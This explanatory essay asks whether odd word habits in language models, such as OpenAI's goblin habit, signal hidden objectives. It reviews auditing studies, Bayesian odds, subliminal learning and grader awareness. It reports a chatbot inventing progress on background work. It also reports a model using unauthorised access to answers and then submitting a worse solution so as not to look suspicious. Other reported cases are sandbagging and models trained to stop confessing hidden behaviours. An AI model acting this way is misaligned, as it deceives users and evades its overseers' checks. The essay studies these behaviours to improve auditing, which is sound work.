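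Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using only the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. They looked for repeated differences and then checked them on new prompts. They found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with formatted equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

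Kempf and colleagues tried the same methods on a model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. They found that its answers were shorter and contained more factual errors, which were real side effects of the training. They did not find the hidden assumption, because the model had never expressed it in the answers they collected.

They also looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and mainly found differences in formatting. They suspect that such methods may be inherently poor at producing abstract explanations. That is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for an objective, who would have to infer from "uses more vertical bars" that a model uses more tables, and then work out why it prefers them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of different models, and presents its method as a first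 step that other tests must follow up.

OpenAI has also searched for unexpected failures by looking at how users react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and considered whether ChatGPT had contributed. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

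The closest example to a word habit was a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue. In another conversation, it promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and then invented progress. A model might do that because it aims to make its work look finished, or merely because it learned how people talk about unfinished work. Sheahan does not report a hidden objective or a test that would distinguish between these explanations.

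The search covered GPT-5.1, in which goblins had already become more common, but none of the published examples mentions them. Many users may have found the goblins funny, and a search that starts with unhappy users would tend to miss a habit that people enjoy.

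## How strong is a word habit as evidence of a hidden objective?

The auditing game showed that a hidden objective can produce strange habits. To judge how worrying a habit is, an auditor also needs to know how often models without a hidden objective develop the same habit. Similarly, most people with pneumonia cough, but so do many people with colds.

Like any diagnostic test, a word habit has four possible outcomes:

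| | Hidden objective | No known hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Visible habit | The auditing-game model, which put chocolate in recipes to please reward models | OpenAI's models, which mentioned goblins |
| No visible habit | A model with a secret loyalty to a country, which ordinary conversation may never bring out | An ordinary Qwen model, tested for an interest in owls |

The right-hand column is less certain than the left. OpenAI found a reward that probably explains the goblins, but its post describes no test for a hidden objective. In the owl case, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used an unmodified Qwen model as a control. None of the model's 300 answers to questions asking it to choose an animal mentioned an owl. This is evidence against one habit and one preference, but the model could still have others that nobody looked for.

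Odd word habits also cause false alarms in practice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for another team to investigate. Two were sandbagging, or hiding their ability on a test. The other three were harmless, but the first team could give any of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the investigators had flagged all three harmless models and only one of the two sandbaggers. The harmless models' habits had often made them look suspicious. Double negatives also misled the classifiers that the investigators used to look for deception inside the models.

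Only one of the four flags was correct, a lower rate than the two in five expected from picking models at random. Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the first team was trying to cause confusion, which no one does in ordinary training. But the game shows that experienced auditors can mistake a harmless habit for a sign of something worse.

### Working out the odds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 10,000 models have a hidden objective. A certain habit appears in 60 of those 100 and in 4,950 of the other 9,900. If an auditor picks out every model with the habit, 60 of those 5,010 models, or 1.2 per cent, will have the objective. Among all the models the figure is 1 per cent, so the habit is very weak evidence of the objective, even though most models with the objective have the habit.

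Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

new odds = old odds × (rate of the habit with the objective / rate without it)

Here the rates are 60 and 50 per cent, so the habit multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

Now suppose the auditor counts only habits that also change when the model's beliefs about its grader change. Say that 50 per cent of models with the objective have such a habit, and 2 per cent of models without it. The auditor then picks out 50 models with the objective and 198 without it, so the chance that a flagged model has the objective is about 20 per cent. The result depends heavily on both the starting estimate and the rate of false alarms:

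| Invented evidence | Rate with the objective | Rate without it | New estimate, starting from 1% | New estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the habit | 60% | 50% | 1.2% | 12% |
| The habit also shifts with beliefs about the grader | 50% | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| The same, but with more false alarms | 50% | 10% | 4.8% | 36% |

The third row may be more realistic than the second. Højmark and colleagues found that the original gpt-oss-120b, which nobody had trained to exploit its grader, leaned 33 points towards the grader in the test of code style. An auditor has to decide how large a shift counts as a positive result. A 10-point threshold would flag both models that had learned to reward hack, but also the original gpt-oss-120b. A 50-point threshold would not flag the original, but it would miss the reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5. The original may also seek reward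 to some extent, in which case flagging it would be partly correct.

Finding more habits adds little evidence when they share a cause. Goblins, gremlins and raccoons probably became common for the same reason, so an auditor who has counted the goblins learns little from the other two. Ten habits that each multiplied the odds of a hidden objective by 1.2 would together raise a 1 per cent estimate to about 6 per cent, but only if they were independent. An auditor who checks thousands of words will also find something odd in almost any model. Finding a strange habit is then equally likely with and without a hidden objective, so it doesn't change the odds.

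A word habit can be good evidence of something other than an objective. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the subject: "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." If models rarely swear when their work is going well, a swear word is a useful sign that a task has gone wrong, but it doesn't reveal what the model is trying to achieve.

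### Traits that leave no telling words

The lower left of the table is the most worrying outcome, because the auditor has no habit to notice. Research on *subliminal learning* shows how a model can acquire a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

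1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes says "cats", although its training data contained only numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers see this effect most consistently when the teacher and student models come from the same model.

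Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason why a shared starting point would matter. In a simplified version, both models start with weights w, and a small change d turns the starting model into the teacher. Let J be the table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

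step = η × JᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by d measures how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

d · step = η × |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the task is about. If the teacher got its change d from one small step of training on cat-loving text, moving in the same direction also makes the student fit that text at least as well as before. When the two models start from different weights, they have different tables J, so the result is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds, though transfer could still happen.

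*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a shared starting point is required. It argues that the structures linking a love of cats to a pattern of numbers are essentially accidental, so two models will share them only if they started out very similar.

Experiments published in October 2026 contradict that claim. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models for which they could vary the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

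| What teacher and student shared | Students affected | Median gain in probability among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All these pairs of Pythia models had the same architecture. When the architectures differed, the effect still passed to 14 per cent of students. A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger in these models but isn't necessary. The largest effects between different Pythia models often appeared only after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, so effects in normal use may be smaller.

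Tang and colleagues also found that the signal could be simple. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. In Pythia models, these random lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. In four OLMo models, they produced only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt seems to matter more there.

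Developers also train students on a teacher's probabilities for each next token, instead of on the teacher's text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tested. The text did not mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities could still favour the word "bear" at points where neither model wrote it. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the effect in the cases the researchers tested.

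In these experiments, how strongly a teacher showed its preference only partly predicted how much of it the teacher passed on. A teacher trained on documents that stated the preference at the beginning instead of the end showed about as strong a preference for bears but passed on much less of it. Counting a model's visible habits may therefore be a poor way to predict what it will pass on to later models.

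Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter, but Tang and colleagues later produced it in a Pythia model by training all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training. With no instructions, it did so in 13 per cent, not far above the original model's 9 per cent.

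Vo and colleagues found a trait that persisted in a model even when its answers didn't show it. They trained a model to love owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated, and repeated the process for ten generations in three separate chains. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the next generation in 56 per cent and the tenth in 21 per cent. When the researchers removed the usual instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers. Its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as that of the owl-loving teachers. Adding the tenth generation's difference to the original model made it mention owls in 19 per cent of its answers, even without the instructions.

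An auditor could not copy this method directly, because the researchers needed the owl-loving teachers to know which direction to measure. A fondness for owls is also far simpler than an objective. But the experiment shows that training can leave a trait in a model without any sign of it in the model's words.

There is some evidence of the same gap in commercial models' awareness of their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. It detected them even when neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without aiming to please it, so this finding isn't by itself evidence of a hidden objective.

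### What would make a habit informative?

If a minimal pair shows that the grader gives a bonus for "goblin", the auditor knows that the grader needs repair. But the bonus is weak evidence of a hidden objective. It may even make the habit less suspicious, because a bonus is enough to explain the habit without any goal.

A habit that earns no bonus can be stronger evidence of a hidden objective than one that does. The auditing-game model's colour words in Spanish, for example, matched its beliefs about graders but not what its actual grader rewarded, which is hard to explain by ordinary reinforcement. The auditor would still have to rule out luck, imitation and rewards for something else in the same answers.

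When a habit spreads beyond the setting in which it was rewarded, the auditor mostly learns about the training process. Spread within a single training run suggests that the habit carried over through weights the model uses in many settings, while spread that begins only with the next model suggests that the earlier model's answers were reused in training. Both can happen without a hidden objective. A habit that appeared whenever the model had signs that someone was scoring it, and at no other time, would be better evidence of one.

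Several seemingly unrelated quirks can be strong evidence of a hidden objective if something other than a shared subject connects them. Goblins, trolls and raccoons are all creatures, and a tendency toward whimsical writing explains them well enough. The auditing-game model's quirks involved chocolate, atomic numbers and film recommendations, which have nothing in common except that the model was trained on documents describing them as things reward models score highly.

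A common theme can also come from the training text. Kocher and colleagues took a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in Python code, and sorted the words that gained most from training into groups. One group concerned baking and another concerned code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capital letters. These came from the headings of the training documents, but an auditor who didn't know that might have spent a long time looking for a purpose behind them.

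People also readily find themes that aren't there. The 25 people in Verplanck's study became certain of a rule in a meaningless series of pictures. A proposed theme is more convincing if it predicts a new quirk. An auditor who suspects that a model has the objective of pleasing reward models could look up another supposed preference of reward models and check whether the model follows it.

A word habit comes closest to being evidence of a model's aims when it changes with the model's beliefs about the grader, because the change shows what the habit is for. A model that stops mentioning goblins when it learns that the grader dislikes them, even though users enjoy them, is probably not just repeating a word. But this test can detect only objectives that involve the grader. A model with a secret loyalty to a country might choose its metaphors without any thought of reward. Højmark and colleagues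 also warn that a model may think about graders when it is programming and not when it is chatting, so a negative result in one setting doesn't rule out a positive result in the other.

### Are the goblins like the paperclips?

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a very capable AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The goblins can be compared to this because they seem to show, on a small scale, how a narrow reward can produce behaviour that spreads beyond its original setting.

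The goblin habit spread through shared weights and perhaps reused answers, which can happen even if a system isn't clever enough to plan for it. The comparison therefore also offers a reply to one objection to the paperclip story. The economist Joshua Gans has argued that a runaway system would need to create more capable versions of itself to gain power, and that the problem of controlling them would give it a reason to hold back.

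That reply is right about how habits spread, but it leaves out that Bostrom's paperclip system is dangerous because it looks for new ways to make paperclips and treats people as obstacles or raw material. Nobody has reported a model that rewrote a user's files to include more goblins, or tried to get around OpenAI's ban on them. If a model did want goblins, we would expect it to choose tasks that allowed them and to find other ways to include them when it couldn't use the word. We wouldn't expect either behavior from a model that only had a habit of writing "goblin". Gans's objection concerns a system that plans, so the goblin habit isn't evidence for or against it.

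The goblins are also less clear evidence than the comparison implies, because OpenAI's audit couldn't separate a reward for goblins from a reward for playfulness. The case does support a more modest claim, which the paperclip story also depends on, that training can produce behaviour developers didn't ask for, in contexts where they didn't reward it.

An overused noun is easy to detect because anyone can search for it. The next unintended habit might be a change in how often a model uses its tools, how confident it sounds or which side of an ambiguous question it presents first. A word search wouldn't find these changes, and users would be less likely to joke about them online.

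Some unintended habits surely go undetected, but a single discovery can't show how many. If one unintended habit in ten involved a distinctive word, there would be about nine unnoticed habits for each such word, but if nine in ten did, there would be hardly any. Nobody seems to have measured the real proportion.

### Removing the sign and leaving the cause

If training has simply made an annoying word too likely, developers can solve the whole problem by removing it. But the word may be the only visible sign of a hidden objective, and removing it would then make that objective harder to detect.

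Suppose a developer adds a penalty for "goblin" to the reward. If the grader had been rewarding the word itself, the penalty can cancel that out. If the grader rewards whimsy, the model may switch to other whimsical words, such as "raccoon". And if the model chooses its words to get high scores from the grader, it may learn only that this grader penalises "goblin", and keep choosing words for the same reason. The model uses "goblin" less often in all three cases, so the developer can't tell from the count which one has happened.

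Højmark and colleagues make this argument about reward-seeking in general. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward can score as well as one that has the goals its developers intended, so training cannot favour the second over the first. Penalising bad behaviour might then change the model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its goals. They describe this as a possibility, with some preliminary support from Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

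In the invented example, the test of beliefs about the grader would have flagged 50 of the 100 models with a hidden objective before the penalty. If developers remove the habit from all 10,000 models, the auditor has no habit to test and flags none, but the 100 models still have their objective. Because no model has the habit, its absence is no longer evidence against a hidden objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained against one kind of warning, a model's confession to its hidden behaviours. They found prompts that made their models confess, had another model rewrite the confessions to leave out anything revealing, and trained the models on the edited answers. The models then confessed much less often, but still showed their hidden behaviours more than the original model did. This shows that a model can stop giving the warning while the problem remains. It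 isn't a clean test of what would happen if training suppressed the warning by accident, because the same training included examples of the hidden behaviours.

Changing a model's instructions can hide a habit even more easily. Vo's models stopped showing their owl habit when the researchers removed the usual instructions. A capable model might also hide a warning sign on its own. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

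Training against a symptom sometimes removes its cause. In Taylor's game, a single correct demonstration of the test was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance, but only if it came from the test on which the model was underperforming. Those models had been trained directly to underperform, so a model that did it to protect a goal might be harder to correct.

A developer can reduce the risk by saving a copy of the model before removing a habit, and testing that copy with minimal pairs and contrasting beliefs about the grader. It would also help to leave a related sign unpenalised. For example, the developer could penalise "goblin" but not "gremlin", and count both. If "goblin" disappeared while "gremlin" became more common, the penalty would probably have moved the habit to another word. If both declined, that would be more encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the problem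 was fixed, because the model may treat the two words as nearly the same and learn to avoid both.
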